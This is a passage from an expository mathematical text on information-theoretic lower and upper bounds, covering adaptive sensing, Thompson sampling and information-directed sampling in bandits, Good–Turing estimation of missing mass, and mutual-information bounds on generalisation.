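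Their result assumes that the number of defective items is known, so the laboratory can choose a good pool size in advance. Bshouty (2026), in *A Tight Scale-Locality Bound for Partial Detection in Non-Adaptive Group Testing*, studies the case where this number is unknown and the aim is to find any ℓ defective items. A pool is informative only if its size suits the number of defective items, because a large pool nearly always tests positive when there are many and a small pool nearly always tests negative when there are few. A non-adaptive design has to include pools suited to every possible scale of that number, which takes on the order of ℓ ln²(n/ℓ) tests. An adaptive laboratory could first estimate the number with roughly ln n tests and then use pools suited to the estimate, saving about one logarithmic factor. So adaptivity can help in group testing too, if the best design depends on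 something the laboratory does not yet know.

The advantage in sparse recovery also disappears if the method is deterministic and has to work for every vector. An opponent can then choose a vector for which every measurement returns zero. The method makes the same sequence of measurements for all such vectors, so that sequence could have been fixed in advance. Price and colleagues give a lower bound of order k ln(n/k) measurements for deterministic methods, adaptive or not. Adaptivity often helps in experiments anyway. *Reinforcement Learning of Adaptive Acquisition Policies for Inverse Problems* (2024) suggests that one explanation is that the worst-case theory assumes the best possible measurements and recovery method, which practical systems rarely have.

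### When information underestimates the number of queries

A lower bound based on information assumes that every query could be as informative as its answer format allows. *The Information Complexity of Decision Trees* (Agarwal, Ben-David and Blais, 2026) shows how misleading this assumption can be. In its example, an algorithm has to decide whether a string of k bits contains a 1, reading one bit at a time. Half the time the string is all zeros, and otherwise it has a single 1 at a random position.

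With k = 1,024, reading the bits in order until a 1 appears takes 768 queries on average. The results have an entropy of only 4.16 nats, or 6 bits, because most answers are predictable zeros. Information therefore gives a lower bound of only 6 queries. Even if the algorithm may err a third of the time, the number of queries grows in proportion to k, while the information grows only like ln k.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that information measures the size of a decision tree rather than its depth. When one tree processes many independent inputs at once, the logarithm of the number of leaves it needs, divided by the number of inputs, approaches the information required for one input. Information also limits the number of queries if each query may test whether any bit in a chosen set is 1, or whether all of them are. One such query solves the example, and in general the number needed is at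 most a constant times the information, provided the algorithm may succeed with slightly lower probability.

### Matrices, graphs and quantum states

The problem that Price and Woodruff solved by keeping track of b also arises in other recent lower bounds for adaptive queries. *Testing MAX-CUT in the Adjacency Matrix Model* (2026) studies a tester that estimates how well a graph can be cut in two by asking whether chosen pairs of vertices are connected. Estimating this to accuracy ε takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ queries if the tester chooses them all in advance. The proof that this many are needed fails for adaptive testers, because earlier answers influence which pairs they ask about next. A general conversion from adaptive to non-adaptive testers gives a lower bound on the order of only 1/ε², but bounding the information in the whole sequence of answers improves this to 1/ε³.

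Knowledge about a hidden matrix often strengthens the signal much more slowly than knowledge about a single hidden position. In *Lower Bounds on Adaptive Sensing for Matrix Recovery*, Kacham and Woodruff (2023) hide an n × n matrix of low rank r, built from products of normal values, in noise near the level where recovery becomes impossible. Because normal values have light tails, aligning one measurement with this matrix takes on the order of n nats of information, compared with ln n for a single position. Non-adaptive methods need on the order of n² measurements, as many as the matrix has entries. An adaptive method can use about nr measurements per round, but it takes on the order of ln n rounds. Kacham and Woodruff proved that any method using substantially fewer than n² measurements per round needs at least on the order of ln n/ln ln n rounds.

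*Matrix-Vector Complexity of Low-Rank Approximation* (2026) describes a case where most of the uncertainty remains after each query. The searcher multiplies a random d × d matrix by chosen vectors to learn about a hidden k-dimensional subspace. After q queries, the part of the subspace in the remaining d − q directions is still uniformly random. A unit vector in those directions has an expected squared overlap with the subspace of at most k/(d − q). With d = 1,000 and k = 1, 500 queries raise this limit only from 0.001 to 0.002.

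In quantum tomography, a physicist estimates an unknown quantum state by measuring many identical copies. Keskin, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Lower Bounds for State Tomography with Limited Entanglement*, point out that each outcome changes the probabilities assigned to the possible states, so a bound on the mutual information from the first measurement may not apply to the next. They instead use *Fisher information*, which measures how strongly the outcome probabilities respond to a small change in the state. They calculate it for one fixed state, so changing beliefs about the state do not affect it. The contributions of successive measurements add up, even if earlier outcomes determine later measurements. A further inequality converts the total into a bound on mutual information. *Near-Optimal Oracle Bounds for Isotropic Rounding* (2026) uses a similar approach for adaptive queries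 about a convex body.

For a d-dimensional state, a target error of ε, and joint measurements on up to k copies at a time, Keskin and colleagues show that the number of copies must be at least of order

d³/(ε²√k) for k up to d², and d²/ε² beyond that.

A non-adaptive method already achieves this order, so adaptivity can save at most a constant factor. The proof uses states close to a thoroughly mixed one, where no measurement gives much more Fisher information than any other good choice. Measuring copies jointly in blocks of 100, however, reduces the total number needed by a factor of about 10 if d is at least 10.

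## Choosing actions by sampling from current beliefs

In the search for a hidden signal, every measurement took the same effort and only the final answer mattered. In a bandit, every draw also gives a reward, so a player who uses a round to learn may give up some reward. *Thompson sampling*, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, handles this trade-off by sampling at random from the player's current beliefs.

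The player starts with a prior distribution over possible worlds, each of which specifies the reward distribution of every action. In each round, the player draws one world from the current posterior, takes the action that would be best in that world, and updates the posterior with the observed reward. The probability that the player takes a given action therefore equals the current posterior probability that the action is best.

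Suppose an old treatment works half the time, and a new one has a success rate of either 3/4 or 1/4, with equal prior probability. A player using Thompson sampling first chooses between the treatments with equal probability. If the player tries the new treatment and it works, the probability that the new treatment is better rises to 3/4, so the player chooses it next with probability 3/4.

Let A* be the action with the highest mean reward in the true world. The player's *regret* is the total reward lost by not taking A* in every round. In the first round of this example, the player picks the worse treatment half the time and loses 1/4 on average when that happens, so the expected regret is 1/8. (In this section, T is the number of rounds and no longer the selector.)

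### How information limits regret

Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, bounded the regret by treating A* as a hidden variable that the player gradually learns. Suppose there are K actions with rewards between 0 and 1. Fix a round and everything the player has seen before it, let p_a be the current probability that action a is best, and let R_a be the reward that action a would give in this round. The player takes action a with probability p_a, independently of A*, so the expected regret of the round is

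r = Σ_a p_a (E[R_a | A* = a] − E[R_a]).

This has the form of a selection bias in which the actions are the branches and A* is the selector. The difference in brackets is an action's mean reward given that it is best, minus its overall mean reward. Rewards between 0 and 1 are sub-Gaussian with σ at most 1/2, so the earlier inequality for a single branch bounds this difference by √(D_a/2), where D_a is the KL divergence between the action's reward distributions with and without that condition.

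The player sees only the reward of the action taken. The expected information gain about A* is therefore

g = Σ_a p_a I(A*; R_a) = Σ_a Σ_b p_a p_b D(law of R_a given A* = b ‖ law of R_a).

Keeping only the terms with b = a shows that g ≥ Σ_a p_a² D_a. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of a sum of K terms is at most K times the sum of their squares, so

r² ≤ K Σ_a p_a² D_a/2 ≤ Kg/2.

A round with a high expected regret must therefore also have a high expected information gain. By the chain rule, the expected gains over all rounds add up to at most H(A*), the entropy of the best action under the prior. A second use of Cauchy–Schwarz, this time over the rounds, gives

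E[regret over T rounds] ≤ √(½ · K · H(A*) · T).

With 10 actions that are equally likely to be best and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 339, or 0.034 per round. If one action has a 90 per cent prior chance of being best and the others share the rest equally, the entropy falls from 2.30 to 0.54 nats and the bound falls to 165. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) applies the same reasoning to a player who first sees data from an expert, and shows that such data lower the expected entropy by their mutual information with A*. The regret is an average over the prior, so the bound is not guaranteed to hold for a player whose prior is badly wrong.

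Russo and Van Roy compare their result with two bounds that don't depend on the entropy. An earlier analysis of Thompson sampling gave an upper bound of 14√(KT), or 4,427 in this example. This is smaller than the entropy bound only if H(A*) exceeds 392 nats. For every K and T, there is also a prior under which no method can have an expected regret below √(KT)/20, or about 16 here. *A Bit Better?* (2021) shows that using a different measure of information gain divides the worst-case bound by √(¼ ln K). The result is √(2KT), which is an improvement once there are more than about 54 actions.

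The information here is about A*, which stays the same in every round, and the player wants to gain it. The player can gain at most H(A*) nats, which limits the total loss. In reporting, by contrast, the information is about the noise in the data, and Russo and Zou call it "bad information usage" because it allows larger errors. Sampling from current beliefs still generally leaves the sample means of the actions biased, as other adaptive sampling rules do.

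### Learning about one action from another

The proof above discards everything that one action reveals about whether another is best. The *information ratio* keeps track of it:

Γ = r²/g.

If Γ is at most some constant C in every round, the same argument bounds the expected regret by √(C · H(A*) · T). For unrelated actions, C = K/2. At the other extreme, where the player sees the rewards of all the actions after every round, the selection-bias bound applies directly to r and gives C = 1/2.

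Linear rewards lie between these extremes. Each action has d known features, and its mean reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. To bound the ratio, Russo and Van Roy arrange the differences in a K × K matrix with entries

M_ab = √(p_a p_b) (E[R_a | A* = b] − E[R_a]).

The diagonal entries sum to r, and the squares of all the entries sum to at most g/2. The square of the diagonal sum is at most the rank of the matrix times the sum of the squared entries, so Γ is at most half the rank. Learning that action b is best changes the expected reward of every action only through the d weights, so the rank is at most d and Γ ≤ d/2.

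The table gives the bounds for 1,000 actions that are equally likely to be best, over 10,000 rounds.

| What one round reveals | Largest information ratio | Bound on expected regret |
|---|---|---|
| The reward of one unrelated action | 500 | 5,877 |
| The reward of one action, linear in 5 features | 2.5 | 416 |
| The rewards of all actions | 0.5 | 186 |

Seeing the parts of a reward separately also helps. Suppose a player funds up to m of d projects, earns the average of their returns, and sees each return. If the returns are independent given the past and lie in a range of width 1, the ratio is at most d/(2m²). When m is 10 and d is 100, the bound is 1/2, even though there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten projects.

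Other kinds of structure have similar effects. According to *Multi-scale exploration of convex functions and bandit convex optimization* (2015), if the actions lie on a line and the losses are convex, the bound for a slightly modified form of Thompson sampling has a power of ln K in place of K. *Sparse Optimistic Information Directed Sampling* (2025) considers linear rewards in which only s features matter. It cubes the regret in the numerator of the ratio and shows that this version is at most a multiple of s. The resulting regret bound grows like T^(2/3), faster than √T, but it can still be smaller when there are many features and few rounds, because the limit on the ratio depends on s instead of the total number of features.

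The entropy can also overstate how much the player needs to learn. Suppose the actions are a million directions around a circle, and the reward depends on the cosine of the angle from the best one. Identifying the best direction exactly takes 13.8 nats, but finding it to within a degree takes only 5.9, and playing that approximate direction lowers the reward by less than 0.0002 per round. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions* (2018) uses this idea to replace the exact hidden parameter with a "blurry" version that conveys far less information.

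The prior can matter in another way when rewards are unbounded. *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit* (2026) studies linear rewards with a normal prior on the weights and normal noise of standard deviation σ. Apart from logarithmic factors, the regret has an initial part that grows with the spread of the prior and a later part of order σd√T that does not depend on that spread.

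### An action that is never best

Thompson sampling never takes an action that is certain not to be the best, even if that action would reveal which one is. *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) gives an example with K ordinary actions, one of which always pays 1 while the others pay 0. If the paying action is number k, an extra action pays 1/(2k). Taking the extra action once reveals k, but it never pays more than 1/2, so Thompson sampling never takes it.

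With K = 1,000, Thompson sampling tries the ordinary actions one at a time and makes 499.5 mistakes on average before finding the right one. Taking the extra action first loses less than 1 unit of reward in total. In this example, a player who cared only about the next reward would also start with the extra action, because its average reward is 0.0037, compared with 0.001 for each ordinary action. If the extra action's reward were a thousand times smaller, that player would ignore it, as Thompson sampling does, even though it would be just as informative.

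The example depends on one action revealing something about the others. In *Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes*, Sellke and Valiant (2026) proved that if the actions are independent under the prior, Thompson sampling takes a wrong action at most twice as often, on average, as any other method. No smaller factor is possible. The result confirms a 2014 conjecture, and they credit the proof to an early version of the AI model GPT-5.6.

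For a single round, the factor of two can be derived directly. Let p be the largest of the probabilities p_a. The optimal choice is the most likely action, which is wrong with probability 1 − p. Thompson sampling is wrong with probability 1 − Σ_a p_a², which is at most 1 − p² = (1 − p)(1 + p) ≤ 2(1 − p). The full proof extends this to any number of rounds by comparing two independent copies of the world and swapping the actions that the player has not yet observed.

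### Information-directed sampling

Russo and Van Roy's answer to the revealing action is to choose actions by the information ratio itself. *Information-directed sampling* (IDS) computes the expected regret Δ(a) and the information gain g(a) = I(A*; R_a) for every action, then chooses the probabilities π(a) that minimise

(Σ_a π(a)Δ(a))² / Σ_a π(a)g(a).

In the example with 1,000 ordinary actions, Thompson sampling starts with a ratio of 126. The extra action has a ratio of 0.14, so IDS takes it, which reveals the answer. IDS would still take it if its reward were a thousand times smaller.

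When several actions have the same expected reward, IDS also chooses the most informative one. Suppose a reward of 1 is hidden at one of 1,024 positions, and the player may spread a bet evenly over any set of positions. The bet pays 1 divided by the size of the set if the set contains the right position. Every bet on positions that are still possible has the same expected reward. Thompson sampling bets on one position at a time and loses 511.5 on average. IDS bets on half of the remaining positions each time, finds the right one in 10 rounds, and loses about 9.

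The ratio includes only information about A*, because other facts about the world may not affect the decision. Russo and Van Roy imagine a shop that can display as many products as it likes to a customer, who always picks their favourite. Displaying everything is always best, so H(A*) = 0 and there is nothing useful to learn. A rule designed to learn the customer's whole ranking would sometimes hide the favourite to find out which product came second.

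At most two actions need positive probability, so a program can find the minimum by checking pairs of actions. The randomness is sometimes essential. In the example with two treatments, suppose the new one has only a 10 per cent chance of being better. IDS tries it with probability 12.5 per cent, and Thompson sampling with probability 10 per cent. A deterministic rule that chose the old treatment at this point would provide no new information, so the beliefs would stay the same and the rule would choose the old treatment forever. If the new treatment were better, the regret would grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

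For the same beliefs, the ratio under IDS is never larger than under Thompson sampling. Every regret bound above that was derived by bounding Thompson sampling's ratio therefore also holds for IDS. This doesn't guarantee lower total regret in every problem, because IDS looks only one round ahead. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Multi-Objective Bandits* (2026) applies IDS to problems with several objectives.

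Hirling, Nicoletti and Celani (2025), in *Information-directed sampling for bandits*, compared IDS with the exact optimal policy in two-coin problems where later rewards count for less. If one coin wins with probability θ and the other with probability 1 − θ, but the player doesn't know which is which, both coins are equally informative. IDS then takes the coin that looks better, which is the optimal policy. With θ = 0.7 and equal initial beliefs, the total regret never exceeds about 1.25, however long the game. If one coin is known to be fair, as with the old treatment, IDS gives up on the other coin too soon, but its regret still grows only logarithmically with the effective length of the game, like that of the optimal policy. Hirling and colleagues also added a parameter that changes the relative weight of regret and information. Giving information more weight than in standard IDS usually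 brought the policy closer to the optimum, but sometimes caused too much exploration.

*Information-Directed Sampling for Causal Bandits* (Elahi, Kocaoglu and Ghasemi, 2026) studies actions that intervene in a system whose causal graph is known, such as setting a treatment on, setting it off, or leaving it alone. In one example with these three options, leaving the treatment alone has only an 8 per cent chance of being best, given the graph and a uniform prior on its unknown probabilities. The entropy of the best action, A*, is then 0.917 nats instead of ln 3 ≈ 1.099, which lowers the regret bound by 8.7 per cent. In the paper's simulations, information-directed sampling (IDS) had less regret than a version of Thompson sampling that used the same graph, and both did better than methods that ignored it.

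These simulations used 1,000 random draws from the posterior to estimate the regret and information gain. Even with three actions, the guaranteed margin of error for the information gain was 1.39 nats, but a reward of 0 or 1 can reveal at most 0.69 nats. The theorem that allows for this sampling error can therefore be vacuous even when IDS performs well in practice.

### Does less entropy always mean less regret?

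The entropy bound is only an upper limit on regret. In the example with the revealing action, the player starts with 6.9 nats of uncertainty about A* and can remove all of it with regret of less than 1. A lower bound on regret must therefore depend on how much each action can reveal, as well as how uncertain the player is.

In 2014, Russo and Van Roy knew of no general lower bounds that depended on the prior. In *On Bits and Bandits* (2024), Shufaro, Merlis and colleagues introduced the first lower bounds on Bayesian regret that depend on the information a player accumulates. They also show how many bits from an outside source, obtained without losing reward, can replace a given amount of regret. *The Value of Mechanistic Priors in Sequential Decision Making* (2026) derives a lower bound from the entropy that remains after a player consults a model of the system. In that setting, Thompson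 sampling's regret is within a factor of order √(ln K) of the lower bound. As the model's advice lowers the remaining entropy, regret falls roughly in proportion to the square root of that entropy.

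## Estimating the probability of an event chosen from the sample

Unlike a bandit player, an analyst with a finished sample cannot take more draws, but may still want to estimate the probability of an event that the sample itself determined, such as the next record being of a kind not yet seen. *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (Feldman, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studies the general problem, in which the analyst has n independent draws from an unknown distribution and knows the rule that determines the event from the sample.

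The obvious estimate of the event's probability is its frequency in the sample. The error of this estimate is an ordinary selection error, so it is bounded by the mutual information between the event and the sample. For some events, however, the estimate is zero for every sample, and the analyst needs a different one.

### Outcomes not yet seen

The *missing mass* of a sample is the total probability of all outcomes that do not occur in it. Suppose someone rolls a ten-sided die ten times and gets

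3, 8, 3, 1, 5, 3, 9, 8, 6, 5.

The values 2, 4, 7 and 10 are missing, so if the die is fair, the missing mass is 0.4. Someone who doesn't know the probabilities, or even how many sides the die has, can't calculate the missing mass. The frequency of the missing values in the sample doesn't help, because it is zero by definition.

The *Good–Turing estimator* of the missing mass is F_1/n, where F_1 is the number of outcomes that occur exactly once. Here 1, 6 and 9 occur once, so the estimate is 0.3. Alan Turing devised the formula while working on the Enigma code in the Second World War. I. J. Good published it in *The population frequencies of species* (1953) and gave Turing much of the credit. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Turing had a simple argument for it, but Good later forgot the details.

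We can estimate the missing mass by leaving out each draw in turn and checking whether its outcome is missing from the other n − 1 draws. This happens exactly when the outcome occurs once in the full sample, so the fraction of such draws is F_1/n. Each left-out draw had no part in determining which outcomes were missing from the others, so this fraction estimates the missing mass of a sample of n − 1 draws, which is nearly the same as that of a sample of n.

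The small difference between n − 1 and n accounts for the whole bias. An outcome with probability p is missing from n draws with probability (1 − p)^n, so the missing mass averages Σ p(1 − p)^n, while the estimate averages Σ p(1 − p)^(n−1). The estimate is therefore too high by

Σ p²(1 − p)^(n−1) ≤ 1/n,

because p(1 − p)^(n−1) is never more than 1/n. For ten rolls of the fair die, the two averages are 0.349 and 0.387.

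Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, showed that for a large number of draws n, the worst-case mean squared error of the Good–Turing estimator is between 0.608/n and 0.618/n, and that no estimator can have a worst case below 0.25/n. With 10,000 draws, Good–Turing's root-mean-square error is thus at most about 0.008. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) gives an estimator whose bias is smaller by an exponential factor, but reducing the bias can lower the squared error only slightly, since Good–Turing's bias with 10,000 draws is at most 0.0001. These guarantees are for absolute error, and *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) shows that no estimator can guarantee a small relative error for every distribution.

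The set of missing outcomes contains much information about the sample, because it determines which outcomes occurred. Its probability is still easy to estimate, because removing one draw barely changes the set. Feldman and colleagues restate a classical result on this kind of stability. If γ is the average probability of the region in which the event changes when one draw is removed, the leave-one-out estimate from n draws has a mean squared error of at most 1/(2n) + 3γ. For the missing set, γ is at most 1/n, so the mean squared error is at most 3.5/n.

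### A rule with memorised exceptions

The same method works within a region V that the analyst fixed beforehand. The restricted Good–Turing estimator is F_1(V)/n, where F_1(V) counts only the outcomes in V that occur once. Among die values above 5, 6 and 9 each occur once in the sample, so the estimate is 0.2. The unseen values above 5 are 7 and 10, so the true probability is also 0.2. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) used this version to estimate the chance of finding a new item from a fixed set of interesting ones.

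Feldman and colleagues' main application is a classifier that memorises its exceptions. Suppose a program learns English past tenses from 10,000 verbs drawn at random from a large body of text. The program uses a base rule that adds "-ed", and it memorises the correct form of every verb in the sample. The base rule is wrong for 4,200 of the draws. Most of these are common verbs such as "go" and "say", but 30 are irregular verbs that occur only once in the sample.

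The program makes no mistakes on the sample, so the empirical estimate of its error is zero. It would be zero for any base rule, however bad, because the program has memorised every example in the sample. Its true error is the probability that the next verb is both irregular and new, which is the missing mass within the base rule's error region. The restricted estimator gives an estimate of 30/10,000 = 0.003.

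Feldman and colleagues derive this estimator by subtraction. The error region's total probability is easy to estimate from its frequency in the sample, which is 0.42 here. The part of the region that the sample already covers has an estimated probability of 0.417, the share of draws that are irregular verbs occurring at least twice. The difference, 0.003, is the estimated probability of the part the sample doesn't cover.

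Rajaraman and colleagues' formula for the mean squared error also works within a fixed region, where it gives roughly

(F_1 + 2F_2)/n² − F_1²/n³,

with F_2 the number of outcomes that occur twice. If 20 irregular verbs occur twice, the root-mean-square error is about 0.0008.

In practice, the base rule and its error region usually come from the same sample as the estimate, which can make the estimate badly wrong. If someone looks at the die rolls and picks the region {1, 6, 9}, the values that occurred once, the restricted estimate is 0.3, but the true missing mass is zero because the region contains no unseen value. If they pick {2, 4, 7, 10}, the values that never occurred, the estimate is zero but the true missing mass is 0.4.

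Retraining the base rule with each draw left out would take n training runs, and can give a wrong estimate if the base rule is unstable. In an example from Feldman and colleagues, half the probability lies on one common input and the other half is spread over n² rare ones. The base learner returns a perfect classifier when the sample size is odd and one that errs on all rare inputs when it is even. For an even sample size, the memorising classifier is wrong about half the time. The empirical estimate is zero, as always, and the leave-one-out estimate is also zero because every reduced sample has an odd size. The restricted estimator keeps the classifier trained on the full sample, counts the rare inputs seen once, and correctly gives about one half.

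### How information bounds the error

Write M(V) for the missing mass in region V, and Z_V = F_1(V)/n − M(V) for the error of the restricted estimator. Each possible region is a branch, and the sample selects one of them. Feldman and colleagues proved that

E[Z_V²] ≤ c(I + 1)/n,

where V is the selected region, I is its mutual information with the sample, and c is a constant that does not depend on the distribution or the selection rule.

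The first step is to show that, for a fixed region V, Z_V is sub-Gaussian apart from a bias of at most 1/n. The draws are independent, and replacing one changes F_1(V)/n by at most 2/n. By McDiarmid's inequality, F_1(V)/n is therefore sub-Gaussian around its mean with parameter 1/√n.

The missing mass is harder, because a single draw can change it a lot. If one outcome has probability 1/2, the missing mass falls by 1/2 when that outcome first appears. *Concentration Inequalities for the Missing Mass and for Histogram Rule Error* (McAllester and Ortiz, 2003) explains that the standard inequalities of Hoeffding, Bernstein and McDiarmid are too weak here. A stronger bound is possible partly because likely outcomes are hardly ever missing. With 100 draws, an outcome of probability 1/2 is missing with probability 2^(−100). Also, when one outcome is missing, the others have had more chances to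 appear, so they are less likely to be missing. This negative dependence makes the exponential moments of the missing mass no larger than if outcomes went missing independently.

*On the Concentration of the Missing Mass* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2012) uses these facts to prove that the missing mass exceeds its mean by ε or more with probability at most exp(−nε²), and falls below it by ε or more with probability at most exp(−1.92nε²). In the proof, each outcome contributes to the exponent in proportion to its probability. Dropping the outcomes outside V only lowers the total, so M(V) is sub-Gaussian around its mean with parameter at most 1/√(2n). When two variables depend on each other, the parameter of their difference is at most the sum of their parameters, which here is 1.71/√n.

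The second step is the earlier change of measure for squares, which Feldman and colleagues apply to a small multiple of nZ_V². With Berend and Kontorovich's constants, that multiple can be 1/32, and the result is

E[Z_V²] ≤ 32(I + ln 6)/n.

Putting σ = 1.71/√n into the earlier second-moment formula gives a smaller bound. Apart from the bias of at most 1/n, the mean squared error is at most

(2.92/n)(1 + 2√I + 2I).

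Suppose the past-tense program chooses its base rule from a list of 1,000 after seeing the 10,000 verbs. The choice carries at most ln 1000 ≈ 6.91 nats of information, so the root-mean-square error is at most 0.077, compared with 0.17 from the first version. Both bounds are far larger than the estimate of 0.003, because they have to hold for every region and distribution, including those where a third of the sample consists of outcomes seen once. In this example, unseen irregular verbs are rare and their total probability varies little. The theorem shows that the error goes to zero as n grows, but it doesn't give a useful error bar for a program this accurate.

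### Regions from a simple class

A region that depends on a fitted number can carry a large or even unlimited amount of information, so Feldman and colleagues give a second bound that depends only on the regions the rule could have selected. The *VC dimension* of a class of regions, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the largest number of points from which the class can pick out every possible subset. Intervals on a line have VC dimension 2 because an interval can contain both of two points, either one alone, or neither, but it cannot contain the outer two of three points without the middle one.

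If the class has VC dimension d, between 1 and n, the mean squared error of the restricted estimator is at most a constant times

d ln(en/d)/n,

however the sample selects the region from the class. The logarithm comes from counting. Such a class can pick out at most (en/d)^d different subsets of n points, so choosing among these subsets takes at most d ln(en/d) nats. For intervals and 10,000 draws, that is 19 nats.

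Two regions can contain the same draws and still differ elsewhere, so counting subsets of the sample isn't quite enough. The proof uses a finite list of regions, chosen so that every region in the class differs from some region on the list only on a set of small probability. The information bound applies to the choice from this list. Replacing the selected region with the close match on the list changes the error by at most the probability of the set where the two differ plus that set's frequency in the sample. For a class of low VC dimension, these frequencies are close to the true probabilities for all such sets at once.

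Neither bound implies the other. The rule "take the smallest number in the sample as the region" always selects a single point. Single points have VC dimension 1, but the choice can reveal arbitrarily many nats about the sample. Conversely, a rule might produce very complicated regions while revealing little about the sample.

In a class of two-label classifiers, the error regions have the same VC dimension as the classifiers. Converting a classifier to its error region swaps "yes" and "no" at the inputs whose correct label is 1, which cannot change how many points the class can label in every possible way. The bound therefore holds even if no classifier in the class fits the labels well.

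In practical systems, a memorised exception often corrects similar inputs too. Even then, leave-one-out has a mean squared error of order 1/n for a fixed region. Feldman and colleagues leave open whether the error stays small when the region is chosen using the sample. One draw can correct many inputs at once, so the count may change by more than 2/n, and the negative dependence between unseen outcomes may no longer hold.

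### A base classifier that generalises well

The restricted estimator can be inaccurate even when the base classifier *generalises*, meaning that its error on the sample is close to its true error. Feldman and colleagues show this using a larger version of the die example with the region {1, 6, 9}.

If we draw 10,000 times from 10,000 equally likely outcomes, about 3,680 outcomes occur exactly once. A base classifier that errs on exactly these outcomes has an error of 0.368 on the sample, and its true error is also 0.368 because each outcome has probability 1/10,000. Memorising the sample corrects all of these errors, so the combined classifier is perfect. But the restricted estimator still counts all 3,680 outcomes and gives an error of 0.368.

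Such a base classifier would not generalise under every distribution. If all the draws were different and each outcome very rare, its error on the sample would be 1 and its true error close to 0. Feldman and colleagues therefore add a check based on the Good–Turing estimate for the total probability of outcomes seen once. This estimate is 2F_2/n, since a left-out draw matches an outcome seen once in the rest exactly when that outcome occurs twice in the full sample. The base classifier errs only if F_1 and 2F_2 differ by at most 6√n. With this check, the mean squared difference between its sample error and its true error is at most 92/n for every distribution. In the example with 10,000 outcomes, the check allows a difference of 600, and the actual difference has a standard deviation of about 98, so the base classifier nearly always passes and the restricted estimator nearly always fails.

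The error region here carries about 0.66n nats of information, or 6,600 in the example, because one can tell from it which outcomes occurred once. The information bound then exceeds 1 and gives no useful limit. The failure is specific to the estimator, since anyone who knows the rule can see that the combined classifier's error is always zero.

### An event whose probability no one can estimate

For some events, no estimator works, even with unlimited computing power and access to the exact selection rule. Feldman and colleagues' simplest example is a case of reporting the largest of many estimates.

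Each of n records has 2^n + 1 binary coordinates. One special coordinate is always 1, and the others are independent fair coin tosses. The analyst selects the coordinate with the highest sample mean, or the first of them if several tie, and wants to know the probability that this coordinate equals 1 in a new record. This probability is 1 if the analyst selected the special coordinate, and 1/2 otherwise.

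The special coordinate has a sample mean of 1. Each of the 2^n fair coordinates also has a sample mean of 1 with probability 2^(−n), so on average one of them does. The probability that exactly one does is

(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^n − 1),

which is always above 1/e ≈ 0.368. With ten records and 1,025 coordinates, for example, it is 0.368 to three decimal places.

When this happens, two coordinates equal 1 in every record. If the special coordinate was equally likely to be any of the 2^n + 1, nothing in the data distinguishes the two. The selected one has true mean 1 or 1/2 with equal probability. The best possible answer is 3/4, which is off by 1/4 either way, for a squared error of 1/16. Since this situation has a probability of more than 1/4, every estimator has an average squared error of at least

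1/4 × 1/16 = 1/64.

The mean squared error averaged over the possible special coordinates cannot exceed the worst-case error, so every estimator has a mean squared error of at least 1/64 on at least one distribution. When n is large, the best estimator's average rises to about 0.037 if we include the samples in which several fair coordinates equal 1 throughout.

More records do not help, because the number of coordinates grows with them. The choice among 2^n + 1 coordinates can carry up to about 0.69n nats. Averaged over the possible positions of the special coordinate, it actually carries about a quarter of n nats, since the analyst selects a fair coordinate 37 per cent of the time and it can be almost anywhere in the list. A sample mean of n binary values is sub-Gaussian with parameter 1/(2√n), so with 0.69n nats the bound on the bias is

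(1/(2√n)) × √(2 × 0.69n) ≈ 0.59

for every n. The sample mean of the selected coordinate is always 1 and its true mean is at least 1/2, so the error can never exceed 0.5. The bound correctly promises nothing.

When n is 10, this example needs 2^1,025 possible records. A second construction by Feldman and colleagues needs only 2^(n+2), or 4,096. Each record is a string of n + 2 bits that satisfies a secret parity condition, meaning that the number of 1s in certain secret positions is even. With probability at least 1/2, exactly three conditions are consistent with the sample. The event is that a new record satisfies the first of them, which has probability 1 if that condition is the secret one and 1/2 otherwise. No estimator has a mean squared error below 1/36. The construction resembles one in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023), which found a trade-off between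 how well some algorithms learn and how well anyone can estimate their error.

A third construction needs only 2n² possible records, or 200 when n is 10, and gives a lower limit of 1/576. If the number of possible records grows more slowly than n, the event's frequency in the sample is always accurate for large n. Feldman and colleagues leave open what happens when the number grows at a rate between n and n².

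All three constructions use the sample to choose an event from a list of roughly 2^n, and this choice can carry on the order of n nats of information about the sample. An impossibility result of this kind could not work with much less, because if the information grows more slowly than n, the earlier second-moment bound shows that the event's frequency in the sample converges to its true probability.

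## Choosing a model or a prompt by its score on shared examples

The past-tense program chose its base rule from a list of 1,000. Every learning algorithm makes a similar choice, usually from a much longer list, when it uses n training examples to pick one of the predictors it could have returned. Each predictor is a branch, with branch value φ_i equal to its average loss on the training examples (for a classifier, the share it gets wrong) and μ_i equal to its expected loss on a new example. Learning algorithms favour predictors with low training loss, so the selection bias is usually negative, meaning that the chosen predictor does worse on new examples than on the training set. The difference μ_T − φ_T is the *generalisation gap*.

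### From mutual information to VC dimension

Suppose the examples are independent, and the loss on a single example is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ for every predictor. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, proved that

|E[φ_T − μ_T]| ≤ σ√(2 I(T; D)/n),

where D is the training set. For losses between 0 and 1, σ is at most 1/2 and the bound becomes √(I/(2n)). Russo and Zou had proved nearly the same inequality for a finite list of branches. Xu and Raginsky apply the change of measure once, to the joint law of T and D, and not separately to each branch. The predictors can therefore form a continuum, such as all the values of a real parameter. They also replace I(T; φ) with I(T; D), which is at least as large but often easier to calculate.

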